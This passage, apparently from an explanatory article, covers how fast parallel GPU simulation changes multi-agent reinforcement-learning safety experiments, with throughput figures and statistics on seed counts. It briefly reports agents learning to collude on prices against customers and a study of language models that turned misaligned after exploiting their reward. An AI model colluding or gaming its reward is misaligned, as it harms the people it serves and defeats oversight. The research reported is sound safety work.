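# How fast parallel simulation changes which multi-agent safety experiments are feasible

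## What a multi-agent safety experiment is and why it used to be slow

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs act in the same simulated world, and each one's results depend on what the others do. Engineers use it to train teams of robots, players of card games and software that sets prices. Safety researchers use it to study, on a small scale, how learning systems fail one another or the people around them. For years these experiments ran so slowly that researchers typically repeated each one only about five times. Simulators that run thousands of copies of the world on a single graphics chip have since made some of them a thousand or more times faster, which changes the questions researchers can use them to answer.

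### Agents, environments and training runs

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which an agent picks an action and an environment (the simulated world) returns an observation in response. The agent picks its action using a rule called a policy, usually a neural network or a table. It also receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

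An episode is one play from start to finish, such as a hand of cards or a simulated battle. A training run is one complete course of learning from scratch, often many thousands of episodes long, and it produces one set of trained agents. Chance affects the network's starting weights, the actions an agent tries while exploring, and the order in which it learns from its data. A number called the seed fixes all of these. Two runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of the same experiment, but their agents can end up behaving quite differently.

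With several agents, the standard mathematical object is a Markov game:

$$G = \langle N, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{R_i\}, \gamma \rangle$$

There are $N$ agents and a set $S$ of states the world can be in. Agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$. The function $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R_i$ gives agent $i$'s reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Both $P$ and $R_i$ depend on the actions of all the agents, so no agent controls its own reward alone. If all the $R_i$ are identical, the agents form a team. If the rewards always add up to the same total, the game is a pure contest. Most situations of interest lie between these two, and in most of them each agent observes only part of the state.

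### Two learning methods

Q-learning works by keeping estimates. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the agent stores a number $Q(s,a)$: the discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Suppose it takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

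The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one because otherwise it might never retry an action that did badly once. The estimates fit in a table for a small game, and a neural network replaces the table for a larger one.

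Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to keep any single update from changing the policy too much. The agent first acts for a while under its current policy. The algorithm then estimates the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of each action taken, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that situation, and shifts the policy to maximise

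$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \min\left( r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \right) \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, not a reward. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action that had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. After the update, the agent discards the old data and collects a new batch.

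The simplest way to extend either method to several agents is to give each agent its own copy of the algorithm and its own reward, and have it treat the others as part of the environment. Researchers call such agents independent learners. The main alternative lets agents share information during training but not afterwards, which suits a team with a single owner. Independent learners are the more natural model of systems that rival companies build and run separately.

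### Which failures the experiments look for

A multi-agent safety experiment tests whether a particular failure emerges, how often, and under which conditions, whereas most multi-agent research measures how high a score a method can reach. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three types, according to the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

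Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In an example from driving, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the specialised pair's 40 simulations all used the same two models, they measure how often that pair fails, but not how often the same training would produce a pair that fails.

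Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. Overfishing is the textbook case. Each fisher gains by catching a little more, but together they use up the fish. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark that put 15 language models in charge of such shared resources. Even the best model kept the resource from running out only 54% of the time.

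In a market, by contrast, cooperation between sellers is the failure, and it is called collusion. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins at adopting stations rose by 28% where two stations shared a local market. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. It is suggestive, but outsiders can see only the margins, and researchers cannot rerun the same market with different software.

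*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that naming collusion in a taxonomy doesn't establish which rules of interaction are enough to produce it, whether it needs a minimum number of agents, or whether a modest change of rules would stop it. Answering these questions takes an experiment, in which someone builds the situation, varies one thing at a time and counts what happens. All three failures translate readily into Markov games. The drivers get identical rewards, the boats get partly opposed rewards, and the sellers get a reward equal to their profit, with the customers who pay it left outside the game.

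### What an experiment costs

The time such a study takes follows from four numbers:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{settings} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{steps per run}}{\text{throughput}}$$

Settings are the variants being compared, such as different rewards, maps, group sizes or algorithms. Throughput is the total number of environment steps simulated per second across all parallel copies.

One example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit of a small army in the video game StarCraft II. After its release in 2019, it became the most widely used test in the field. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub et al., 2022) found that 2 million steps was the most common training length in papers. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis et al., 2023) reports that one copy of the original game ran at 83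 steps per second on a map with five units a side. At that speed, a single run needs about 6.7 hours of simulation. Comparing four algorithms on six such maps with five seeds each takes 120 runs, or 33 days. Running a thousand seeds of one algorithm on one map would take nine months.

These figures are rough. They leave out the time spent on learning, and laboratories could shorten the wait by running several copies of the game on separate processor cores. The number of steps also depends on the algorithm. PPO discards its data after each update, so Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten times as many steps for methods like it as for methods like Q-learning, which can reuse old experience.

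Rutherford and colleagues also timed training on a much simpler task. One run took an hour and ten minutes with an older software library, so 1,024 consecutive runs would have taken about 50 days. Their own library finished 1,024 runs in 198 seconds.

Adding agents worsens every term of the formula. Throughput falls because each step requires an observation and an action for every agent. On a StarCraft map with 27 units on one side and 30 on the other, Rutherford and colleagues measured 27 steps per second, a third of the speed on the small map.

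Steps per run go up because each agent's learning changes what the other agents' actions earn. Imagine two sellers that learn by Q-learning in a game with one decision per episode. Seller A has learnt that a high price earns 1, because seller B also charges a high price. B then discovers that undercutting earns more. The market's rules haven't changed, but A's high price now earns 0, so its estimate is out of date. With a learning rate of 0.1, A has to post the losing price seven times before the estimate drops below one half, and by then B may have changed its price again. The usual proof that Q-learning settles on the right values assumes that the environment doesn't change. Independent learners keep changing each other's environment, and Gorsane and colleagues note that convergence guarantees are therefore weak.

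Multi-agent experiments need more seeds because games with several agents tend to have more than one stable outcome, just as drivers can all keep left or all keep right. Which outcome a run reaches can depend on accidents early in training, so a single run is weaker evidence than it would be with one agent. There are also more settings to vary, because the experimenter must choose how many agents there are, what each can see, whether they move in turn or at once, and how much they remember.

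### Few seeds and few environments

Researchers cut back on seeds and settings, the two terms that were easiest to reduce. Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published between 2016 and April 2022. Half used only one environment and, by Rutherford and colleagues' reading of the survey, a further 30% used two. Papers usually reported 10 to 20 runs with an earlier StarCraft environment but only around five with SMAC, and Gorsane and colleagues suspect the reason was the amount of computation SMAC required. Of the 75 papers, 22 did not state how many runs lay behind their results, 26 gave no measure of how much the runs differed, and only one used a statistical test.

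Evidence this limited can reverse a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues took the original SMAC data, in which the algorithm QMIX beat another, VDN, across 14 maps, and repeated the analysis on six of those maps, a typical number for a paper. The difference in performance disappeared, and VDN appeared to learn from less experience than QMIX. In safety work, missing a failure is worse than getting a ranking wrong, and five runs will usually miss a failure that emerges in one run out of twenty.

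The survey covers only cooperative research, so it provides no direct evidence about studies of conflict or collusion. Computing time was also only part of the explanation. In a shorter version of their paper, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2024) attribute the narrow choice of environments to both computational burden and the lack of a common codebase. Habit probably contributed too. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) examined research in which agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data. A slow simulator hardly delays training in such research, yet five seeds was still the most common number.

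The habit has continued even though some of its causes are gone. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found most of the same problems. Two recent papers on new multi-agent methods also use few repeats. *MAGIC* (2026) uses five seeds. *TANDEM* (2026) trains one policy per method and tests it on 100 unseen episodes, explicitly trading repeats for breadth under a fixed computing budget. Like the 40 driving simulations, those 100 episodes provide evidence about particular trained agents, not about the training that produced them.

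### Many runs and many agents

"Population" has two easily confused meanings in this field. Pierucci and colleagues use it for a large number of agents that interact with one another. A statistician would use it for the 1,024 training runs that Rutherford and colleagues completed in 198 seconds. Each run had its own world with a few agents, and nothing that happened in one world affected another. It is clearer to call agents that share a world a "group of agents" and many independent repeats of the same experiment a "population of runs."

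Running many simulations supports different conclusions from running one simulation with many agents. A thousand runs of a pricing game are a thousand independent tests of whether collusion emerges, but a single market with a thousand sellers is only one test, however many prices they post, because the sellers react to one another. Finding out whether that market's outcome was a fluke requires running more markets. A fast simulator helps with both kinds of scale, but both use the same chip's memory, and a chip that can hold a thousand small simulations can hold far fewer with a thousand agents in each.

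## How running everything on one chip makes training faster

A computer that trains agents usually has two kinds of chip. Its central processor (CPU) has a few to about a hundred cores, and each core can work quickly through a long and varied list of instructions. Its graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simpler units that apply one operation to many numbers at once. The GPU is the most common example of an accelerator, a chip built for this kind of bulk arithmetic. Neural networks consist almost entirely of bulk arithmetic, so researchers run them on the GPU. For a long time they left the environment on the CPU because it was written as an ordinary program, and much of the training time was spent moving data between the two chips.

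### One step in the old pipeline and in the new

For simple tasks in which a few agents learn by PPO, Rutherford and colleagues ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel and updated the policy after every 128 steps. In the old pipeline, the CPU computes each agent's observations in every copy and sends them to the GPU, where the policy network picks actions. The GPU sends the actions back, and the CPU advances every copy by one step. A run of a million environment steps repeats this cycle 62,500 times, with a transfer in each direction every time, and one chip mostly waits while the other works. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) estimates that training with the standard libraries runs at hundreds to thousands of steps per second and leaves modern GPUs only 5 to 20% busy.

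In the new pipeline, the data stay on the GPU until training is over. The environment's state, such as positions, health points or prices, is stored in arrays in the GPU's memory, and each step of the environment is arithmetic on those arrays. The policy network reads its observations from the same memory and writes its actions there. The CPU only starts the program and collects the trained policies at the end.

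*Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026) traces how this became practical. An early system called WarpDrive ran multi-agent environments on the GPU, but building it meant programming the chip in CUDA, a low-level language that put off many machine learning researchers. JAX, a Python library, removed most of that obstacle by translating ordinary-looking Python into accelerator code. In 2021 Hessel and colleagues described Anakin, a design that kept both the environment and the learning on the accelerator. Lu and colleagues popularised it a year later with PureJaxRL, a set of short programs that were easy to copy and change. Rutherford and colleagues then brought the same design to a wide range of multi-agent tasks with their library, JaxMARL.

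### Where the speed comes from

Two JAX operations do most of the work. The first, `vmap`, takes a function written for one case and turns it into a function that handles a whole batch of cases at once, which is what programmers mean by vectorisation. The second, `jit`, compiles a function, which means that it translates the function into efficient instructions for the chip before running it. A simplified multi-agent training program looks like this:

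```
def train(seed):                                  # one training run
    policies = new_networks(seed)                 # one network per agent
    worlds = vmap(reset)(16 random keys)          # batch over copies
    repeat 488 times:
        repeat 128 times:
            obs = vmap(observe)(worlds)           # batch over copies
            actions = vmap(act)(policies, obs)    # batch over agents
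            worlds, rewards = vmap(step)(worlds, actions)   # over copies
            save obs, actions, rewards
        policies = vmap(ppo_update)(policies, saved data)   # over agents
    return policies

train_many = jit(vmap(train))                     # batch over runs, compile
results = train_many(seeds 1 to 1024)
```

Batching over agents works only if all the agents' networks have the same shape. The `vmap` in the second-to-last line is unusual because it batches entire training runs, so 1,024 separate experiments advance in lockstep, each with its own networks and worlds.

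Batching copies of the environment speeds up simulation only when there are many copies. Rutherford and colleagues compared the speed of their environments with that of the originals, using agents that acted at random, on an A100 GPU and a 64-core CPU. All figures are in steps per second, summed over the copies.

| Environment | Original on CPU, 1 copy | JAX on GPU, 1 copy | JAX on GPU, 100 copies | JAX on GPU, 10,000 copies |
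|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spread (agents cover landmarks) | 83,000 | 5,500 | 520,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Hanabi (cooperative card game) | 2,100 | 1,400 | 110,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Overcooked (cooks share a kitchen) | 1,900 | 3,600 | 300,000 | 17,000,000 |
| Ant (agents share one robot's joints) | 1,800 | 270 | 18,000 | 760,000 |
| StarCraft, 5 units a side | 83 | 540 | 45,000 | 2,700,000 |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |

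A single copy of simple spread runs fifteen times slower on the GPU than on the CPU, because every GPU step takes a fixed amount of time to launch its operations and one tiny world uses very little of the chip's capacity. A batched step (copies divided by throughput) takes about 180 microseconds for one copy, 190 for a hundred and 250 for ten thousand, so running 10,000 copies takes only about 40% longer than running one. But in the large StarCraft battle, going from 100 copies to 10,000 makes each batched step almost six times longer, because a world with 57 units fills the chip sooner. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), which describes a library for macroeconomic models with many learning agents, reports a similar limit. Throughput levelled off once the number of copies multiplied by the number of agents reached about 10,000, and beyond that point the running time grew in proportion to this product.

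Evidence on the cost of copying data comes from *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of five simulated electricity markets whose developers timed the same environment code in three layouts. With 64 copies, running everything on the GPU was 2.3 to 22 times as fast as running everything on the CPU. It was 2.3 to 33 times as fast as the traditional split between the two chips. It follows that in at least one market the split was slower than leaving both parts on the CPU. Moving only the policy to the faster chip made matters worse. (These timings include the policy's choice of actions but no learning.)

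Compilation removes the pauses that occur when ordinary Python sends the chip one small operation at a time, and the compiler can merge several small operations into one. *JaxMARL-BC* tested its JAX code on both a CPU and a GPU. On the CPU, the code was already 94 to 179 times as fast as the original software, and the GPU multiplied that speed by at most 7.7. The CPU speedup also reflects everything else the rewrite changed, so it doesn't measure the effect of compilation alone. Still, most of the gain came from better software and would have been available without a GPU.

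### JaxMARL's speed-up, taken apart

Using PPO on a simple particle task, Rutherford and colleagues trained one set of agents about 14 times faster than existing libraries could. Training many sets at once cut the time per run by a factor of up to 12,500. PureJaxRL had shown the same pattern with single agents, with speedups of 10 times for one run and 4,000 times for many at once.

The 1,024 runs that JaxMARL finished in 198.4 seconds used QMIX, a form of Q-learning for teams. They averaged 0.19 seconds per run, compared with 70 minutes in the older library, PyMARL, and Rutherford and colleagues report this as a 21,500-fold speed-up. They also timed a single Q-learning run in JaxMARL at 130 seconds but don't specify that it used QMIX, so the following split is approximate. The first three sources of the speed-up (batched worlds, no copying and compiled code) cut the time from 70 minutes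 to 130 seconds, a factor of 32. Batching the runs accounts for the rest, cutting the time per run from 130 seconds to 0.19, a factor of about 670.

The 0.19 seconds per run is an average, since all 1,024 runs trained in parallel and each took the full 198 seconds. Someone who needs only one trained team gets it about 32 times sooner, and training the other 1,023 alongside it adds about a minute. An experiment that measures how often a failure emerges gets the full speedup because it needs many runs, but an experiment that depends on one very long run does not.

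The second factor also depends on a single run leaving most of the chip idle. Rutherford and colleagues' Q-learning runs on the particle tasks used only 8 copies of the environment each, so 1,024 runs needed about 8,000 copies, which a GPU handles easily. In Hanabi, by contrast, a single PPO run already used 1,024 copies and took seven and a half hours to complete ten billion steps. Batching a thousand such runs would require a million copies, far past the point where extra copies add little running time.

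### Faster than what?

The size of a speed-up depends heavily on what the new system replaces. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) timed a new version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, against three existing ones. It was 37 times as fast as a single CPU process, 5 times as fast as an earlier GPU simulator and 1.04 times as fast as Google's current one.

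The number of CPU cores matters just as much. In the table above, the CPU runs only one copy. If all 64 cores of that machine ran simple spread without slowing one another down, they would reach 5.3 million steps per second, and the GPU's advantage would shrink from about 480-fold to 7.5-fold. Similarly, the factor of 21,500 would shrink to about 1,100 for a laboratory that could run 20 PyMARL experiments side by side at full speed. Full speed is optimistic, however. *Jaxolotl* (2026), which presents a suite of single-agent tasks, reports that on a desktop machine, running two training runs of the older software at once raised total throughput, but running more than two reduced it.

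A third choice is whether to time simulation alone or the whole training run. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) reports both for robots that help a person with a disability to wash, eat or scratch an itch. In simulation alone, its environments ran 139 to 412 times as fast as an older simulator, Assistive Gym. Training was only about 25 times as fast, with 40 million steps taking 20 minutes instead of 8.3 hours. The paper describes the training comparison as "indicative rather than controlled".

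The gap between the 412-fold speedup in simulation and the 25-fold speedup in training seems to come from the baseline rather than the learning algorithm. Assistax trained at roughly 33,000 steps per second, close to its speed in simulation alone. Assistive Gym ran one copy in the simulation test, at 97 to 228 steps per second, but several in parallel during training. It took 8.3 hours to train for 40 million steps, or about 1,300 per second. The 25-fold figure is the better guide to what a researcher gains. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated human partners for each task. Training them one after another would take about nine days at Assistax's 20 minutes each, or seven months at Assistive Gym's 8.3 hours each.

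Some of the largest speedups reflect an especially slow original simulator. *PowerZooJax* (2026) reports throughput gains above 2,000-fold for power-grid tasks in which the CPU version had to call a separate numerical solver. The gain was smallest for a task whose steps were mostly simple arithmetic, which the CPU version already ran quickly. Other speedups come partly from simulating less. Jaxolotl's developers replaced a physics-engine robot with a moving point in one environment, and JaxMARL approximates StarCraft without the original game engine. These simplifications save computing time, but they take programming effort and also make the simulation less faithful to the original.

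Speed figures can be misleading because some developers count environment steps, while others count one transition per agent. In a world with a thousand agents, the second count is a thousand times larger for the same amount of simulation.

### Fast simulators by other routes

Training can also be fast without JAX. Suarez argues that only some environments, such as those with heavy physics, are worth putting on a GPU, and that most researchers would do better to write a simple simulator in C, a compiled language that runs far faster than Python. His library, PufferLib, includes 12 environments written this way, each of which simulates more than a million steps per second on one CPU core. Outside contributors, many with no reinforcement learning experience, wrote about half of the environment code.

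The data must still cross to the GPU, but PufferLib hides most of the delay. It runs twice as many copies of the environment as the policy handles at once, so the CPU can advance one half while the GPU picks actions for the other. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* reports training at up to 4 million steps per second on one GPU with small networks. Version 5.0 also records the GPU's sequence of operations once and replays it, which removes much of the overhead that `jit` removes.

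The speed difference between the two routes depends on the task. Karten and colleagues trained a network of about 2 million parameters on the video game Pong, reaching 35.5 million steps per second with a JAX version of the game and 854,000 with PufferLib's C version, a 42-fold difference. Suarez reports a top speed of 5 million steps per second for small networks in PufferLib 3.0, which is still about seven times slower than the JAX result. Pong is close to an ideal case for a GPU, though, because its state is a few numbers and its rules hardly branch.

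Running the simulator on a GPU is evidently not enough to make training fast if the rest of the training loop is slow. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three simulators in which cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. The oldest, Nocturne, trained at 2,000 steps per second. GPUDrive reached 50,000. It runs on Madrona, a game engine that simulates many worlds at once on a GPU and whose users write their environments in C++. GPUDrive simulated quickly, but its memory layout and the work of assembling batches slowed training. PufferDrive, a rebuilt version based on PufferLib, reached 320,000. The time needed for cars to reach 80% of their goals fell from 48 hours with Nocturne to 1.7 hours with GPUDrive and 4 minutes with PufferDrive, partly because the learning algorithm also improved.

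The main obstacle to using JAX used to be programming time, since an expert might spend months rewriting one environment. Coding agents are now reducing that time. Karten and colleagues had an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite existing environments, and used automated tests to compare each result with the original. One was a Pokémon battle simulator of more than 100,000 lines, and training on it went from 681 steps per second to 15.2 million. A Game Boy emulator, whose instructions must run in strict order, stayed on the CPU and gained only a factor of 1.5. Another obstacle is that each collection of environments tends to need its own version of every algorithm. Jaxnasium, by Ponse and colleagues, runs a single version of PPO on more than 300 environments, and in a multi-agent environment it creates one independent learner per agent. In their tests, its throughput matched or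 exceeded that of the fastest rival library.

### What fits badly on the chip

Most Q-learning methods with neural networks keep a replay buffer, which stores a large number of past observations, actions and rewards for reuse. When everything runs on one chip, the buffer takes up GPU memory, and every run in a batch needs its own. For this reason, Rutherford and colleagues left Hanabi and the largest StarCraft maps out of their comparison between PPO and Q-learning. They also had to run Q-learning with fewer copies of the environment, because with too many copies new experience arrives faster than the algorithm can learn from it. A Q-learning run on their StarCraft maps took an hour on average, compared with ten minutes for PPO.

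This tempts researchers to study whichever algorithm runs fastest, even if the systems they are concerned about learn differently. Tabular Q-learning largely avoids the problem because the basic method updates one table entry at a time and keeps no buffer. Even when an experiment fits in memory, running more copies gives each PPO update more data, which may change what the agents learn.

Large observations use up memory under any algorithm. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduces a survival game in which agents explore, gather resources and fight, and each agent observes 8,465 numbers at every step. At four bytes per number, 1,024 copies of the game with four agents each would produce about 9 gigabytes of observations in 64 steps. The researchers had to run fewer copies for one algorithm to avoid running out of memory. The game is still fast for its complexity,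 and training four agents for 250 million steps took 57 minutes on one GPU. But the experiments ran for a billion steps, which would take nearly four hours at that speed, and used three seeds. Images are demanding too. *JAXenstein* (2026), which renders first-person views of a maze-like world, was about six times as fast as earlier simulators, partly because it could draw the images at low resolution from the start.

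JAX also requires every array's size to be fixed before it compiles the program, so the number of agents can't change during an episode. JaxMARL sets a maximum at the start, and agents that have left the game submit dummy actions until the episode ends. This hardly matters for a team of five. But if firms can enter and leave a market with room for 100, and an average of 20 are active, four-fifths of the per-agent computation would be wasted.

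Branching code causes a similar waste. A CPU that reaches an "if" runs only one branch. When thousands of copies run as one batch, some will need each branch, so the vectorised program typically computes both for every copy and discards the results that don't apply. Rules with many special cases can therefore require far more computation on an accelerator than on a CPU. This extra work doesn't always cancel out the speedup. The Pokémon simulator has 1,370 move effects and still ran far faster than its baseline, although that baseline was a single sequential server.

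### The ceiling that Amdahl's law sets

Suppose simulation takes up a share $p$ of the training time, and a new simulator makes that part $s$ times faster. The rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Karten and colleagues put simulation at 50 to 90% of training time in a typical older pipeline. If a 100-minute run spends 90 minutes on simulation and 10 on learning, a simulator that is 1,000 times faster cuts the 90 minutes to about 5 seconds. The run still takes just over 10 minutes, so training is 9.9 times faster overall. If simulation took only half the original time, the same simulator would make training about twice as fast. Even an instantaneous simulator would hardly improve on either result.

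A thousandfold gain in throughput on random actions is therefore a poor guide to how much faster training will be, and a single run often trains only tens of times faster. Batching whole runs can exceed this limit because it speeds up learning as well as simulation, but only while the networks are small enough to leave part of the chip idle. When Karten and colleagues trained networks of 200 million parameters, their rewritten single-agent environments took up at most 4% of the training time. Eliminating simulation would make that training at most about 4% faster, and since one network of that size already keeps the GPU busy, a second run would probably take almost as much GPU time as the first.

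## Measuring how much training runs differ

The number of training runs an experiment needs depends on how much runs vary from seed to seed and on whether the researcher is studying the average run or the share of runs that go wrong.

### Why identical experiments end differently

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data. If a few early random actions earn a reward, the agent repeats them, sees more of the situations they lead to and learns less about the rest, so a small early difference between runs can grow. With several agents, what each one happens to learn early also changes what the others experience.

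Some of the variation between runs is only a difference in how fast agents learn. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), agents learned a competitive two-player game by PPO. After the same amount of training, agents from ten seeds beat a random opponent in 55.7% to 93.9% of games. The two weakest were still improving and might have caught up with more training.

Other differences between runs look more permanent. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households. Runs with different seeds seemed to settle into a few distinct tax regimes. When Sharma also let the government pay a universal basic income, average GDP for a given seed typically changed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds.

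Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies with similar returns may still behave differently and fail in different ways. This makes safety testing unreliable, because an apparent improvement after a change may just come from a luckier run. Their training method keeps a policy more random where its value estimates are uncertain, and reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude on robot-control tasks. Variance between seeds therefore depends partly on the algorithm. But a safety researcher studying a system that uses a less consistent algorithm can't simply switch to a more consistent one.

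### When the average describes no run

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) measured the whole distribution of outcomes on some small single-agent tasks in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, 250 times on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs clustered around a score of 20, roughly what random actions earn, and the other 30% clustered around 250. The average of those two clusters is about 89, a score that hardly any run would get. DQN usually failed on this task and sometimes did well, but someone who saw only the average might conclude that it usually learns a mediocre policy.

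Which setting looks best also depends on which part of the score distribution is compared. Patterson and colleagues varied DQN's step size, which controls how far each update moves the network. On Cartpole, one step size gave the best top scores, another gave the best average, and a third gave the fewest catastrophic failures. On another task, Puddle World, the scores had two peaks at every step size. Smaller steps didn't shift the peaks, but they moved more runs into the better one.

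For many safety questions, the share of runs in the bad peak is more useful than the average. Suppose a pricing experiment scores each run from 0 (competitive prices) to 1 (monopoly prices), and the average is 0.05. Every run may have ended slightly above the competitive price, or one run in twenty may have ended in full collusion while the rest stayed competitive. If many firms each train their own agents, the share of bad runs is the expected fraction of markets with the problem. If one developer trains a system once and sells copies to everyone, the share is the chance that every customer gets a bad copy. The average is still the right figure for some purposes, such as estimating the total overcharge across many separate markets.

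Some statistical methods that are good for comparing algorithms can hide rare failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes rankings steadier, but it removes any failure confined to the worst 5% of runs. Researchers can also lose failures by dropping runs that crashed or never converged. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises them to set the rules for excluding runs in advance, report how many they excluded, and treat the crash rate as a result.

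### How many runs it takes to compare two averages

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change of rules alters the average outcome. The standard calculation gives the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with and without the change:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{sig}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in seed. The value $z_{\text{sig}}$ is 1.96 if the researcher accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The value $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\Delta$. With these choices, the formula reduces to about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$.

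In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies this formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs. Scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about a hundred. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. By the same formula, five runs per arm can reliably detect only a gain of about 9 points, while 1,024 could detect one of 0.6 points.

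Verma concludes that most reported small gains would fail this test. But the standard deviation comes from Verma's own experiments, and other systems may vary more or less. Researchers have to measure it for their own system before applying the test, and an estimate from a handful of runs is rough.

The calculation works only if $\sigma$ measures variation between training runs. Extra test episodes of one trained policy, like the 40 driving simulations, don't count as extra runs. Krishnamachari calls treating them as independent evidence pseudoreplication. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model three times with the same reward and measured how strongly its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, but the direction of the effect differed between runs.

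The same problem can arise with a fast simulator. *PowerZooJax* trains only five seeds per task, and its significance tests compare matched pairs of seeds and episodes. With 10 to 50 test episodes per seed, a test can have up to 250 pairs, all from five training runs per method.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies language models that became misaligned after learning to exploit their reward. It includes a stricter analysis that reduces each run to a single score. With four or five runs per condition, the smallest possible p-value in this analysis is 0.008. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.) Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those divisions completely separate the five highest scores from the five lowest.

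Reducing the variance can take less compute than adding runs. One method is pairing, in which the researcher uses the same seeds in both arms and analyses the difference within each pair. If the two arms have equal variance and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.9 would cut Verma's hundred runs per arm to ten. Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in the tax simulator. With 44 runs in total, the basic income appeared to lower a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. When Sharma treated the runs as independent, it was −0.097 to +0.018, which leaves the direction of the effect uncertain.

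Pairing doesn't reduce the variance of the estimated difference if the outcomes are uncorrelated, and it increases the variance if they are negatively correlated. Reusing a seed may not reproduce the same random events, because changing the rules can change the order in which the program draws random numbers. Krishnamachari recommends generating the environment's random events once and replaying them in both arms. In a multi-agent experiment, learning may still amplify a small change until the paired runs have little in common.

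### How many runs it takes to estimate a share

Researchers estimate how often a behaviour emerges by classifying each run as showing it or not. If the behaviour appears in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that none of $n$ runs shows it is $(1-p)^n$. For a behaviour that appears in 5% of runs, the chance that it is absent from all of five runs is 77%, since $0.95^5 = 0.77$. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

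Finding no failures in a few runs is also weak evidence of safety. The last column of the table gives the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that still works when the count is zero. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses this interval for a set of 50 training seeds, where a count of zero is compatible with a true proportion of up to 7.1%.

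| Runs | Chance of missing a behaviour that appears in 5% of runs | Chance of missing one that appears in 1% of runs | Highest plausible share if no run shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 43% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 28% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 16% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 4% |
| 1,024 | practically zero | 0.003% | 0.4% |

Seeing a behaviour once establishes that it can happen. Measuring how often it happens takes more runs. The 95% margin of error for a share is approximately

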